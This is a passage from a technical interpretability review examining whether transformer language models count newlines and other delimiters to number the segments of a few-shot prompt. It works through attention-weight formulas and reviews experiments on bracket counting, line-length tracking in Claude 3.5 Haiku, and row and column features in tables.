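3. They ran the model on the destination prompt, but replaced the internal vectors at the first two closing backticks with those from the source prompt.
4. They recorded the first position in the third string at which the model's most likely next token was a closing backtick.

Suppose the strings have 40 characters in the destination prompt and 12 in the source prompt. The model should predict a third string of about 40 characters if the closing backticks are only sinks, and about 12 if they store the length. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the test five times for each of the 45 combinations of lengths. The predicted length moved to roughly the source length, nearly as accurately as when the model was given the source prompt itself.

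The model relied on the delimiters even though the two long strings were still in the prompt and it could have measured them again from their characters. It also appears to store lengths in a similar way across different kinds of text. The countdown heads' keys at closing backticks, at the ends of DNA sequences and at "-word" match up by length in a nearly linear way (r² between 0.93 and 0.97). The arrangement of keys and queries resembles one that Gurnee, Ameisen and others found earlier in a line-breaking task.

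When Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the countdown signal was strong, they also found it near the ends of cells in text tables with fixed-width columns. Delimiters can thus help this model predict where the next boundary will fall in ordinary text as well as in artificial strings.

This result is encouraging but indirect evidence for the delimiter hypothesis. It shows that a delimiter in a Llama model of this size can hold information about its segment, and that later tokens use it. But that information is the segment's length, not its number in the sequence, and a model could represent that every string has 40 characters without tracking how many strings it has processed. The patch also replaced the delimiters' vectors throughout the model, so it can't show what heads in layer 2 contribute.

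### Telling a sink from a signal

A useful test has to separate what a delimiter always contributes from what it contributes in a particular prompt. Adler and colleagues do this for whole heads by subtracting a head's average contribution and studying the rest, which they split into unusual attention and unusual values. For a single delimiter with weight a, value vector v, and averages ā and v̄ over many prompts, one way to write the split is

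$$a v - \bar a\,\bar v = (a - \bar a)\,\bar v + a\,(v - \bar v)$$

The first term is information in how much the head attends, as with the countdown heads. The second is information in what the delimiter holds, such as a summary of its sentence. For a pure sink both terms are close to zero. The tests in this section differ in how well they detect this:

| Test | Delimiter is only a sink | Delimiter carries a signal |
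|---|---|---|
| Multiply its weight by the length of its value vector | Small result | Usually a larger result |
| Replace its contribution with the average | Little change | Behaviour that depends on the signal gets worse |
| Patch in its vectors from another prompt | Little change | Behaviour follows the other prompt |
| Set its vector to zero | Possibly severe damage | Possibly severe damage |

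Patching is the most informative of these because it shows both that a signal exists and what it represents. Averaging is better for an early head, but only if the average replaces the whole contribution. Averaging only the value vectors would leave the first term in place and miss a signal in the attention weights.

One attention head can use a delimiter as a sink while another reads information from it. Each head has its own queries, although in Llama 3 70B groups of eight heads share their keys and values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that even a token with massive activations is a sink only in some heads. In those heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie close to its key, while in others they are no closer to its key than to those of other tokens. Heads can use a newline without massive activations in more ways, because normalisation hasn't erased its contents. For example, one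 head could use it as a sink while another reads the length of the line it ends.

A delimiter's role can also change with depth. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models need a few layers to pass on a token's meaning before they overwrite it with massive activations. A newline in Llama 2 7B could therefore pass information to other tokens in layer 1 and act as an attention sink from layer 3, so it is risky to infer what an early head does from sinks in later layers. A direct test of head 53 would compare what it copies from delimiters into ordinary words in the first demonstration with what it copies into similar words in the fourth. If the two are the same, the head is not marking segments, however much attention it pays to delimiters.

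## How attention to delimiters can encode their number

Taken literally, the merging of delimiters that Cho and colleagues propose can't record how many there are, because an attention head computes a weighted average. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, no matter how many are averaged.

Suppose a head attends only to newlines, and the n newlines before a token all have the value vector v. The head's output is

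$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, v = v \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j = v$$

because attention weights sum to 1. One newline gives v, and so do five. It makes no difference if the head attends more to the latest newline than to older ones, since the unequal weights still sum to 1. The output can show that a newline occurred earlier, but the count cancels out.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that transformers with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask cannot distinguish the sequence 10 from 1100, because the two contain 0s and 1s in the same proportion. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes the same problem in small trained models, where the softmax removes the count unless the input includes an extra token that the model doesn't need to count.

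The newlines in a real prompt have identical vectors only at the first layer. After that, each vector also reflects the text before it. But if the second newline's vector encodes its number, an earlier layer has already counted the newlines, and how it did so still needs explaining. At some layer, attention has to turn a number of tokens into a difference between vectors. It can do this with a bias token, with two types of delimiter, or by attending evenly to the whole prompt. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, not measurements of Llama 3, and assume that a head gives every delimiter of the same type the same score.

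### Counting against a bias token

A bias token always receives some attention and so provides a fixed reference. The start token is a natural candidate, because exactly one of them comes before everything else. If the head scores each delimiter s_D and the bias token s_B, the total weight on n delimiters is

$$\frac{n\,e^{s_D}}{n\,e^{s_D} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{n}{n+c}, \qquad c = e^{s_B - s_D}$$

and the output is

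$$o = \frac{n}{n+c}\,v_D + \frac{c}{n+c}\,v_B$$

With no delimiters, the output is the bias token's value vector v_B. As delimiters accumulate, the output moves in a straight line towards the delimiters' value vector v_D, and its position on that line encodes the count.

| Preceding delimiters (n) | Delimiter weight, c = 1 | Delimiter weight, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
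| 3 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The constant c determines which counts the head separates best. Going from n to n + 1 delimiters changes the weight by c / ((n + c)(n + 1 + c)), which for a given n is largest when c is about n + ½. With c = 1, the head separates one delimiter from two quite well, but separates three from four slightly worse than with c = 10.

A very small c works much worse for counting. If c = 0.01, one delimiter already takes 99.0% of the attention and four take 99.75%, so the head detects delimiters but barely counts them. A head that attends almost entirely to delimiters would therefore be a poor counter by this method, even though its attention map looks like the best evidence for the hypothesis.

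An attention sink on the start token may help a head count delimiters, because it provides the constant reference that counting requires. Sinks on the delimiters themselves would weaken the hypothesis, since a head copies little from them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a similar role for the start token in a model that predicts the next token from the contexts it has already seen. There, the start token contributes "pseudo-counts", which act like a few extra observations, as c does in the formula above.

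Small trained models use start tokens like this. In one model studied in *Counting in Small Transformers*, the attention weight on the start token became a proxy for the count. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) found that adding a start token fixed severe counting failures in models with RoPE and models with no positional encoding. The fix worked on inputs within the training range but helped less on inputs outside it.

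### Counting with two types of delimiter

A head can also do without a bias token if it attends to two types of delimiter whose proportions change through the prompt. In the template "sentence: X sentiment: Y \n", the input text of segment i comes after 2i − 1 colons and i − 1 newlines, counting the first demonstration as segment 1. If the head scores colons and newlines equally, the newlines' share of its attention is

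$$\frac{i-1}{3i-2}$$

The share at other tokens in the segment is different, as this table shows for a prompt with four demonstrations and a test query:

| Attending token | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Test query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sentence" | No delimiters yet | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Input text | 0 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| Label (final colon in the test query) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.286 |

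Each input text has a different share, so the head's output could in principle identify its segment. But the word "sentence" has the same share in every segment after the first, because each complete demonstration adds two colons and one newline.

Different segments also collide. The third label has the same share as the second input text (0.250). Worse, the final colon, where the model makes its prediction, has the same share as the third input text. The final colon attends to 4 newlines and 10 colons (including itself), and the third input text to 2 newlines and 5 colons, so this is the same problem as 10 and 1100. Changing the relative scores of newlines and colons wouldn't remove these collisions, because the proportions are the same. Adding a bias token would, since 14 delimiters take more attention from it than 7 do.

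### Counting with uniform attention

Finally, a head can spread its attention evenly over all t tokens up to the current one. The n newlines among them then receive n/t of the attention. This share doesn't determine n on its own, because it also depends on t. In the short film review prompt from the first section, the second label is token 20 and follows one newline, so the share is 1/20 = 0.050. In the longer version, the final colon is token 41 and follows two newlines, so the share is almost the same, at 2/41 = 0.049.

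The model therefore needs a separate signal for t. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) shows how to build one with the same uniform attention. If position i has i + 1 tokens up to and including itself, averaging a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere gives 1/(i + 1). Averaging a value that is 1 at each newline and 0 elsewhere gives n/(i + 1), and dividing this by the first average gives n. It is less clear whether Llama has an accurate signal for t, because traces of absolute position fade quickly in the RoPE models that Ruscio and colleagues measured.

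Uniform attention is really an extreme case of counting against a bias token. Suppose a head gives each delimiter r times the weight of an ordinary token, and the start token c times that weight. With n delimiters and m ordinary tokens, the total weights are in the proportions

$$\text{delimiters} : \text{ordinary tokens} : \text{start token} = rn : m : c$$

The ratio of the delimiters' total attention weight to the start token's weight is rn/c, regardless of the number of ordinary tokens. A later layer that computes this ratio can recover the number of delimiters, however selective the head is.

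Both ordinary words and delimiters reduce the start token's share of attention, so a later layer that uses only this share will confuse longer text with extra delimiters. If a head gives each delimiter 8.5 times the weight of an ordinary token, the 11 extra words in the longer prompt's second review reduce the share as much as 1.3 extra delimiters would.

Head 53's focus on delimiters is more consistent with counting by a bias token or by two delimiter types. But a model could also count newlines with heads that attend evenly to all tokens, and a search for attention to delimiters would miss those heads.

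### Spreading the counts out

In all these codes, the values for higher counts are closer together. With c = 1, the delimiter weight rises by 0.5 for the first delimiter and by only 0.05 for the fourth. With two delimiter types, the codes for the fourth and fifth segments differ by 0.008. Even with uniform attention, each further newline makes a smaller relative difference as the prompt gets longer. For a later layer to treat the fourth and fifth segments as differently as the first and second, the model has to spread the values out.

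A feed-forward network can do this. Write ReLU(z) for the function that returns z when it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a delimiter weight x = n/(n + 1), which is the case c = 1, this formula gives exactly the right count from 0 to 4:

$$n = 2x + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{3}{4}\right)$$

Each additional count needs one more ReLU term and makes the formula more sensitive to noise. Between 3 and 4 the slope is 20, so an error of 0.025 in the attention weight shifts the answer by half a count. Between 10 and 11 the slope is 132, and an error of 0.004 is enough to cause the same shift.

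Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, prove that this requirement is unavoidable for a closely related method. Their model attends only to earlier copies of the last token to count how often it has appeared. The softmax gives the model only the reciprocal of the count, and a ReLU network needs a width proportional to the context length to invert it accurately. The attention scores must also grow with the logarithm of the context length.

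This limit is serious for counting hundreds of lines in a long document but minor for a prompt with four demonstrations, which has only 14 delimiters.

Delimiters are also easier to count than most tokens because there are only a few types of them. Yehudai and colleagues show that counting is simple when a model has at least as many dimensions as there are types of token, because each type can have its own direction in the vector. With a larger vocabulary, the directions must overlap and the counts interfere with each other. Counting newlines and colons requires only two separate directions, although other tokens could still add some noise to them.

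### A small model that learned to number regions

The best evidence that training can produce a delimiter-based code comes from *Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Bietti and colleagues, 2024). Golkar and colleagues trained small transformers to count the 1s in each bracketed region of a sequence of 0s, 1s and square brackets. A short example is 0 1 [ 1 0 1 ] 0 [ 1 ], but every training sequence had 512 tokens and four non-overlapping regions. To do this task, the model must work out which region a 1 belongs to. Golkar and colleagues call this the "contextual position", which is essentially the segment index.

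The models had an encoder and a decoder, each with one layer and one attention head. The encoder read the sequence, and the decoder received four tokens, one for each region, and produced a count for each. Most encoders used a causal mask, as Llama does. Golkar and colleagues trained three models for each configuration and scored the four regions separately, because a model could learn some regions and fail on others.

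The best model had a start token and no positional encoding, which makes its encoder easy to interpret. Attention scores in the first layer depend only on which tokens are involved, so a small table of scores for each pair of token types describes the head completely. The table shows that the 1s attend only to the brackets before them.

This is the two-delimiter method. After n_[ opening brackets and n_] closing ones, a head that attends to them equally writes

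$$\frac{n_{[}\,v_{[} + n_{]}\,v_{]}}{n_{[} + n_{]}}$$

into the vector of the current token. Inside region r there have been r opening brackets and r − 1 closing ones, so the opening brackets' share is r/(2r − 1). For the four regions this gives 1, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.57. Between regions the two numbers are always equal and the share is always 0.5. All stretches between regions should therefore receive the same code, whether they come after the first region or the third.

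Golkar and colleagues found this pattern in the trained model. When they projected the attention outputs at the 1s onto their main directions of variation, outputs from different regions separated, but those from all the stretches between regions fell on a single point. This overlap does no harm in this task, because the model can ignore every 1 outside the brackets. In a few-shot prompt, the outputs at the word "sentence" at the start of each later demonstration would overlap in the same way, which would be a problem if later layers depended on which segment the word was in.

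The model also solved the crowding problem. The code for the fourth region (0.57) is close to the between-region value (0.5), but in the keys that the decoder reads, the regions are spread out and clearly separate from the stretches between them. The encoder's feed-forward network probably spreads them out, since it comes between the codes and the keys.

The decoder then uses these keys to find the right region. For each region, it attends to the 1s inside and to the start token, which serves as the bias. If it attended only to the 1s, their number would cancel out, just as the number of newlines does. Golkar and colleagues found that a simple formula for how the value vectors of the 1s and the start token combine closely matched the model's output. The model's predictions also became less sharp for larger counts, as expected if the codes for higher counts lie closer together.

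This small model uses delimiters in two ways. Each 1 gets its position from a mixture of opening and closing brackets, and the decoder gets the number of 1s from a comparison with a bias token. The first method corresponds to the encoding that Cho and colleagues propose.

### When the wrong token becomes the bias

Golkar and colleagues found that several models did well on sequences like those in training but failed on sequences shortened to 300 tokens or reduced to three regions. They traced the failures to the token each model used as its bias.

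One model had no start token. Its encoder worked as before, but its decoder attended to the closing brackets instead. Their value vectors had become almost identical to the start token's in the best model. Every training sequence had exactly four closing brackets, so they could serve as a constant. The model still worked on shorter sequences but failed on sequences with three regions. Another type of solution used the 0s, which make up about half of a random sequence. It worked with three regions but failed at a different length.

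Simplified calculations with the bias-token formula show roughly how the count goes wrong when the bias changes. If four closing brackets serve as the bias and each contributes k, the weight on n ones is n/(n + 4k). With three brackets, it becomes n/(n + 3k), and a decoder calibrated for four would read 12 ones as 16. If the 0s are the bias, cutting the sequence from 512 to 300 tokens would make the decoder read 12 ones as about 20. A model can therefore score almost perfectly in training with a method that depends on an incidental feature of the data, such as the number of brackets or the sequence length.

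A model may not use a start token even when it has one. When Golkar and colleagues added a feed-forward network to the decoder, the model learned to ignore the start token and use the closing brackets as the bias.

Language models are probably less likely to make this mistake, because their training texts vary so much in length and format that few tokens other than the start token appear a constant number of times. But few-shot prompts are much more regular than ordinary text, and a count calibrated on one kind of text could be wrong on another. If Llama's delimiter code depends on the template, tests on one template could easily make it look more general than it is.

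### Why RoPE models found the same circuit

The best model had no positional encoding, whereas models such as Llama use RoPE. But the best RoPE models that Golkar and colleagues trained learned the same circuit, in which 1s attend to the preceding brackets and the decoder attends to the 1s in one region.

RoPE allows this because a head that uses the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions gives near and distant brackets almost the same score. Golkar and colleagues split the encoder's attention scores by rotation speed and found that they came mainly from the slowest pairs, so position had almost no effect on them.

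A head in a large model could do the same, because its slowest pair turns by less than one degree over a 100-token prompt. The newlines that end the first and fourth demonstrations could then have almost the same score.

Different numbers of newlines are harder to tell apart when distance affects the scores. Suppose each newline gets half the weight of the one after it, because it is further from the current token. Four newlines then contribute 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 times as much as the latest one. With c = 1, the delimiter weights for one to four newlines are 0.50, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.65, instead of 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 with equal weighting. The difference between three and four newlines shrinks from 0.05 to less than 0.02.

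Results with the other positional encodings in the study support this explanation. ALiBi reduces attention to distant tokens. Models did no better than chance when this reduction was strong, and performed better the weaker it was. Models with learned absolute positions had trouble ignoring position. They attended more to certain positions, even though none mattered more than the others, and their count estimates were much less accurate.

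Models with RoPE were also easier to train. Models without a positional encoding reached the best accuracy but often failed to find a good solution. RoPE models found one much more often and performed better with three regions. Golkar and colleagues did not work out why, but the result is still encouraging for the delimiter hypothesis because it shows that RoPE need not interfere with a delimiter code, even in a model with only one encoder head.

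Models without the causal mask, however, performed very badly with every positional encoding. Without a mask, each token can attend to all the brackets, so a head that ignores position gives every 1 the same mixture. This may help explain the weak segment index in Lequeu and colleagues' RoPE encoders.

### Two hand-built transformers that segment text

Researchers have also proved that transformers can segment text, choosing the weights by hand instead of training them. Two of these constructions are close to the problem of separating demonstrations, though they mark segments in quite different ways.

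Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, designed a single transformer that can carry out any computation, given a suitable prompt. The prompt contains a program followed by a dollar sign as a delimiter. The transformer then writes down each step as it runs the program. Some tokens appear both in programs and in records of steps, so the transformer has to distinguish tokens before the dollar sign from those after it.

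It finds out in two operations:

1. A head attends evenly to all tokens and copies a 1 from the dollar sign and a 0 from everything else. At position i, the result is 1/(i + 1) if the delimiter has occurred and 0 if it hasn't.
2. A normalisation step divides the result by its own size, which turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 unchanged.

The output indicates whether a token comes after the delimiter, and it doesn't fade with distance. In a few-shot prompt, a similar indicator for newlines would distinguish the first demonstration from everything after it, but not the second from the third, because the normalisation turns both one newline and two newlines into 1.

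Qiu and colleagues use a more informative code to number the instructions in a program, which are rather like demonstrations in a prompt. One head computes n/(i + 1), where n is the number of instructions so far, and another computes 1/(i + 1) from the start token. Normalising the two numbers together removes the common factor:

$$\frac{(n,\ 1)}{\sqrt{n^2+1}}$$

This vector depends only on n, so all the tokens of one instruction can share it, however long the prompt is. A later head can then find an instruction by comparing the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens. The inner product is 1 when the counts match and less than 1 otherwise.

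But the margin shrinks quickly as the count grows. The inner product is 0.707 for counts of 0 and 1, 0.949 for 1 and 2, and 0.997 for 3 and 4. For a softmax head to give the matching token 10 times the weight of its neighbour, it would have to multiply these inner products by about 45 for counts of 1 and 2, and by about 780 for 3 and 4. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming exact arithmetic and replacing the softmax with a function that attends only to the highest score, however small the difference. Their normalisation also acts on one or two numbers at a time, whereas a model such as Llama normalises the whole residual stream vector.

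The other construction does not count delimiters. *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks* (Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues, 2023) considers prompts in which the delimiters aren't obvious. Its example is a list of Shakespeare quotations with the names of the plays, where each name has a slash before it and a semicolon after it, but the quotations also contain commas, colons and dashes that could be delimiters.

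Their transformer tests every possible pair of an example delimiter and a label delimiter, with one head per layer for each pair. It works as follows:

1. For each token, find the position of the latest example delimiter.
2. Find the position of the latest label delimiter.
3. Check that no example contains more than one label delimiter.
4. Compute how probable each token is, given only the tokens since the last delimiter.
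5. Combine the probabilities to get a score for the whole prompt.

A feed-forward network then selects the pair with the highest score. In symbols, it maximises

$$p_0(x_*) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_0(x_i)\,p_0(y_i)$$

where p₀ is the probability of a text under the language model, x_i and y_i are the input texts and labels that the pair of delimiters would produce, and x_* is the text of the test query. The right delimiters should win because they cut the prompt into natural pieces. A wrong pair might leave a play's name attached to half of the next quotation, which is a very improbable text. The number of demonstrations needed to identify the right pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate delimiters.

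The position of the latest delimiter can itself serve as a segment label. In the short film review prompt, the newlines are tokens 11 and 21, so every token in the second demonstration would be labeled 11 and every later token 21. Tokens share a label exactly when they are in the same segment, and the labels don't get closer together as the number of segments rises. If a review gets longer, all the labels after it increase by the same amount.

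However, Abernethy and colleagues give their transformer each token's position as an explicit number and let its attention scores grow without limit. RoPE puts no such number in the value vectors, and Golovneva and colleagues argue that a head with limited scores can have trouble finding the nearest delimiter. The construction also needs many heads. Ten candidate delimiters make 90 ordered pairs, more than the 64 heads in a layer of Llama 3 70B.

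### From possible circuits to learned ones

These constructions show that a transformer can represent a delimiter count and can also segment a prompt without one. But a proof that suitable weights exist is little evidence that training will find them, especially when the proof relies on exact arithmetic or unlimited scores.

The bracket experiments are stronger evidence because training did produce the weights. However, the task directly rewarded identifying which region each 1 was in, and every sequence had the same format. A language model learns to predict the next token in many kinds of text, where the number of preceding newlines is only occasionally useful. Even on the bracket task, many models without a positional encoding never learned the circuit.

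Abernethy and colleagues also tested part of their construction on trained transformers, but the match they report is in how the model infers a rule from the demonstrations. They do not show that trained models segment prompts by comparing pairs of delimiters.

Some evidence suggests that language models learn other kinds of counts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found counting rules in GPT-2 Small as early as the first layer, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found early heads that help a language model count characters since the last newline. Wrong counts in a model's answers are less informative. When Golkar and colleagues gave GPT-4o the bracket task, it got only 2% of the counts right at length 512 when it answered directly, but it may have identified the regions correctly and miscounted the 1s.

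It would be fairly easy to check which method, if any, head 53 of Llama 3 70B could be using. If it counts newlines relative to the start token, the ratio of its total attention on newlines to its attention on the start token should be about twice as high in the third demonstration as in the second, and three times as high in the fourth. If it uses proportions, the balance of its attention between newlines and colons should shift as in the table above. A head that mostly attends to the latest newline would show neither pattern.

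The count reaches the residual stream only if the delimiter and the reference contribute different value vectors. If the start token's value vector is close to zero, the newlines' contribution can still grow with their number, as long as their value vectors aren't also close to zero.

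## Positions that trained models measure from newlines and separators

A model can locate a token by its distance from the last delimiter or by the number of delimiters before it. In the short film review prompt, "the" and "I" open the second and third reviews, and both are three tokens after a newline, but one newline comes before "the" and two come before "I". Conversely, "the" and "nowhere" in the second review both have one newline before them, although they are three and six tokens after it. The encoding that Cho and colleagues propose is only the number of delimiters, since distance from the last newline is not enough to distinguish two demonstrations.

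There is strong evidence that trained models measure distance from newlines. The evidence that they count delimiters comes mostly from tables, and it is stronger for columns than for rows, although rows are more similar to the demonstrations in a prompt.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and many other texts have lines that break at a fixed width. To predict such a break, a model needs to know how many characters the current line has, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at word boundaries, using fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

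They then used a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) to predict the character count, which is the number of characters since the last newline. The probe reached an R² of 0.985. Unlike the segment index, the character count restarts at every newline, so the probe could not have done this well from token position alone.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents the character count with ten features, each active over a limited range of counts, rather than as one number that grows along a straight line. These features are directions in the residual stream that an unsupervised method picks out. One seems to be active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises.

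They also averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. A curve reduces the crowding that affects the simpler counting codes, because it can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors about equally long. On a straight line, 150 values must either sit very close together or stretch to very long vectors. The count is still approximate, and classifiers trained to name the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters.

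Two experiments show that the model uses this curve. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues set the curve's main dimensions to zero in one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, but had little effect elsewhere.

The other experiment changed the count directly. In a prompt with 50-character lines, the last line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". With its full stop and the space before it, the word needs ten characters and only eight remained, so Haiku predicted a newline. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different one, at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

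### How early heads use the previous newline

The count starts to form in layer 0, where five heads together predict it with an R² of 0.93. Gurnee and colleagues describe roughly the same procedure for each of them:

1. For the first few tokens of a line, the head puts all its attention on the previous newline.
2. After that, its attention spreads to the recent tokens of the line, until the newline receives none. The point at which this starts differs between heads.
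3. The head writes an estimate that depends on where its attention is. Attention to the newline means that the line is still short, so the estimate is low. No attention to it means that the line is at least a certain length, so the estimate is higher.
4. The head corrects the estimate upwards if the tokens it attends to are longer than average (about four characters) and downwards if they are shorter. It can do this because the token embeddings already contain each token's length.

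One of these heads attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it promotes character counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it promotes a count of about 40, the length of eight five-character tokens. The other heads switch at different points, so their summed output covers more of the line than any single head could. Heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure using the first estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach an R² of 0.97.

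A simplified model in the same paper shows what the newline contributes. Suppose that each token after the newline takes a fixed share α of a head's attention, the newline keeps the rest, and the newline's value vector is zero. The other value vectors all point the same way, with lengths proportional to the number of characters. After j tokens with lengths ℓ₁ to ℓ_j, the newline's weight and the size of the output are

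$$a_{\text{newline}} = 1 - \alpha j, \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\,(\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_j)$$

With α = 0.05 and four-character tokens, the output triples from 0.8 after four tokens to 2.4 after twelve, because the line is three times as long. If there were no newline to receive the remaining attention, the output would only be the average token length.

In this simplified model, norm-weighted attention would score the newline at zero, even though the count depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues call the newline an attention sink for these heads. Their attention goes there by default, but how long it stays there carries information. Short value vectors on the newlines in Cho and colleagues' maps would therefore not prove that the heads ignore position.

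The procedure also uses the weakness that Golovneva and colleagues describe, which is that a head can't pick out the nearest newline beyond some distance. That distance is different for each of Haiku's heads, and together they use these differences to measure the length of the line.

However, none of this counts newlines. The procedure starts afresh on each line, so it would give "the" and "I" in the film reviews the same value. The heads in layer 2 of Llama 3 70B might likewise measure distance from the last delimiter, which would be a rival explanation for their maps. If so, the weight on that delimiter should fall as the text after it gets longer. This is hard to check from the maps, because in a short template few words are far from a delimiter.

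Later heads compare the current line's character count with the width of earlier lines, which Haiku stores at the newlines that end them. These boundary heads match the count to a slightly larger width, so they attend to the newline when the line is nearly full. The model needs several boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head responds about equally when 5 or 17 characters are left. Llama 3.1 70B similarly stores the length of a string at its closing backticks.

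Other markers can interfere with the measurement. The string "@@" is a delimiter in the output of code comparison tools, where some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, these heads also attended to it, and the model failed to predict a newline. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code or delimiters.

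### Reproducing the curve in open models

For T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers took 1,000 web documents, wrapped them at 150 characters, and trained a linear probe for the character count at every layer of seven open models. They also measured how often models predicted the newlines correctly:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
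|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not given | 0.791 | 5 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma 3 models) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2 models) | 0.363 | 6 |

The main finding also holds for models other than Claude. In most of the models, a linear probe can recover the character count fairly well, and the averages for successive counts form a smooth curve. T-Tech also found individual features that respond to a limited range of counts, such as one in Llama 3.1 8B that peaks near 62 characters.

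One difference from the original results is that the best layer was never one of the first two, whereas the probe on Haiku was already very accurate after layer 1. The results disagree less than they seem to, because layers before the peak at layer 5 could still hold a rougher count, and Haiku's count also becomes more precise over its first few layers.

The curves are also simpler than Haiku's. Three dimensions hold 94–98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, while Haiku's curve needs six for 95%. Some of this difference may come from the data, since T-Tech used one line width and the original study used 28. In the three strongest models, the curve would complete a full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. Because T-Tech used only one width, it's impossible to tell whether the curve adapts to the text.

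Probes on the two Pythia models are about equally accurate, but the larger model predicts newlines correctly almost twice as often. The smaller one seems to represent a count that it makes little use of, so a good probe result isn't enough to show that a model uses the count. The probe on Gemma 3 4B is weak even though its model family predicts newlines well, which suggests that a linear probe can miss much of what a model represents. T-Tech ran no interventions that could settle either case.

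GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of newlines correctly, far fewer than the smaller Pythia 410M, so size doesn't explain the differences in newline prediction either. T-Tech attributes the gap to how much formatted text the training data contains. If that is right, a model might learn to number segments only if doing so helps it predict its training text.

### Letting models choose the size of each step

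Ordinary RoPE advances the position counter by 1 at every token, whether the token is a newline or part of a word. One small experiment let models learn the size of the step instead. The models had six layers and about 6.4 million parameters, and they read English and Chinese Wikipedia one byte at a time. A small network gave each byte a positive step, which started close to 1, and RoPE used the running total as the position. After training, the steps for English text and boundaries were:

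| Byte | Step |
|---|---|
| Lowercase letter | 0.79 on average |
| Space | 1.05 |
| Capital letter | 1.10 on average |
| Full stop, exclamation or question mark | 1.18 on average |
| Newline | 2.12 |
| End of document | 2.90 |

A newline thus moves the counter as far as 2.7 lowercase letters do. Nothing in the set-up favoured newlines at the start, so training pushed text on opposite sides of a boundary further apart. Larger boundaries also get larger steps, which is sensible.

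But the counter still measures length far more than it counts boundaries. A line of 60 lowercase letters advances it by about 47, and the newline adds only 2. If the line doubles in length, the position of everything after it increases by another 47. The counter would be a segment index if newlines had a step of 1 and all other bytes a step of 0, as in Golovneva and colleagues' example of counting sentences with gates, but these models mostly didn't move toward those values, although they could have.

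The learned steps also made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text. In another version, where each layer had its own steps with a maximum of 10, the first layer learned steps close to the maximum for spaces, sentence-ending punctuation and newlines, so newlines no longer stood out. A standard RoPE model cannot change its steps. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that boundaries matter to how a model measures distance, but provides little evidence about whether models count them.

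### Row and column features in tables

Tables are a better place to look for delimiter counts. In Markdown, a common plain-text format, a vertical bar separates the cells and a newline ends each row. The row index is the number of newlines since the table began, so it corresponds to the segment index in a few-shot prompt. The column index is the number of bars since the last newline, so it starts again with every row.

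In an appendix to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks row and column indices in tables. In 20 synthetic Markdown tables, they found one family of features active on the separators of particular rows and another on those of particular columns. They then trained probes for the two indices on larger tables and compared the probes' directions. Neighbouring rows have similar directions, more distant rows have opposing ones, and rows even further apart have slightly similar ones again. Columns show the same pattern, which they call ringing, as does the model's representation of the character count.

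This is a direct sign that a large language model represents how many delimiters have appeared, but the appendix reports no causal test. Unlike with the character count, Gurnee and colleagues did not remove the row or column features, or shift them to see whether the model confused one row with another.

The geometry alone is weak evidence of counting. Ringing appears whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions, and other researchers have found similar curves for colours, dates and years. The row features might respond to a token's distance from the start of the table rather than its row number, since both increase from row to row. Tables with very uneven cell lengths would distinguish the two explanations.

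### Causal tests on Qwen3-4B

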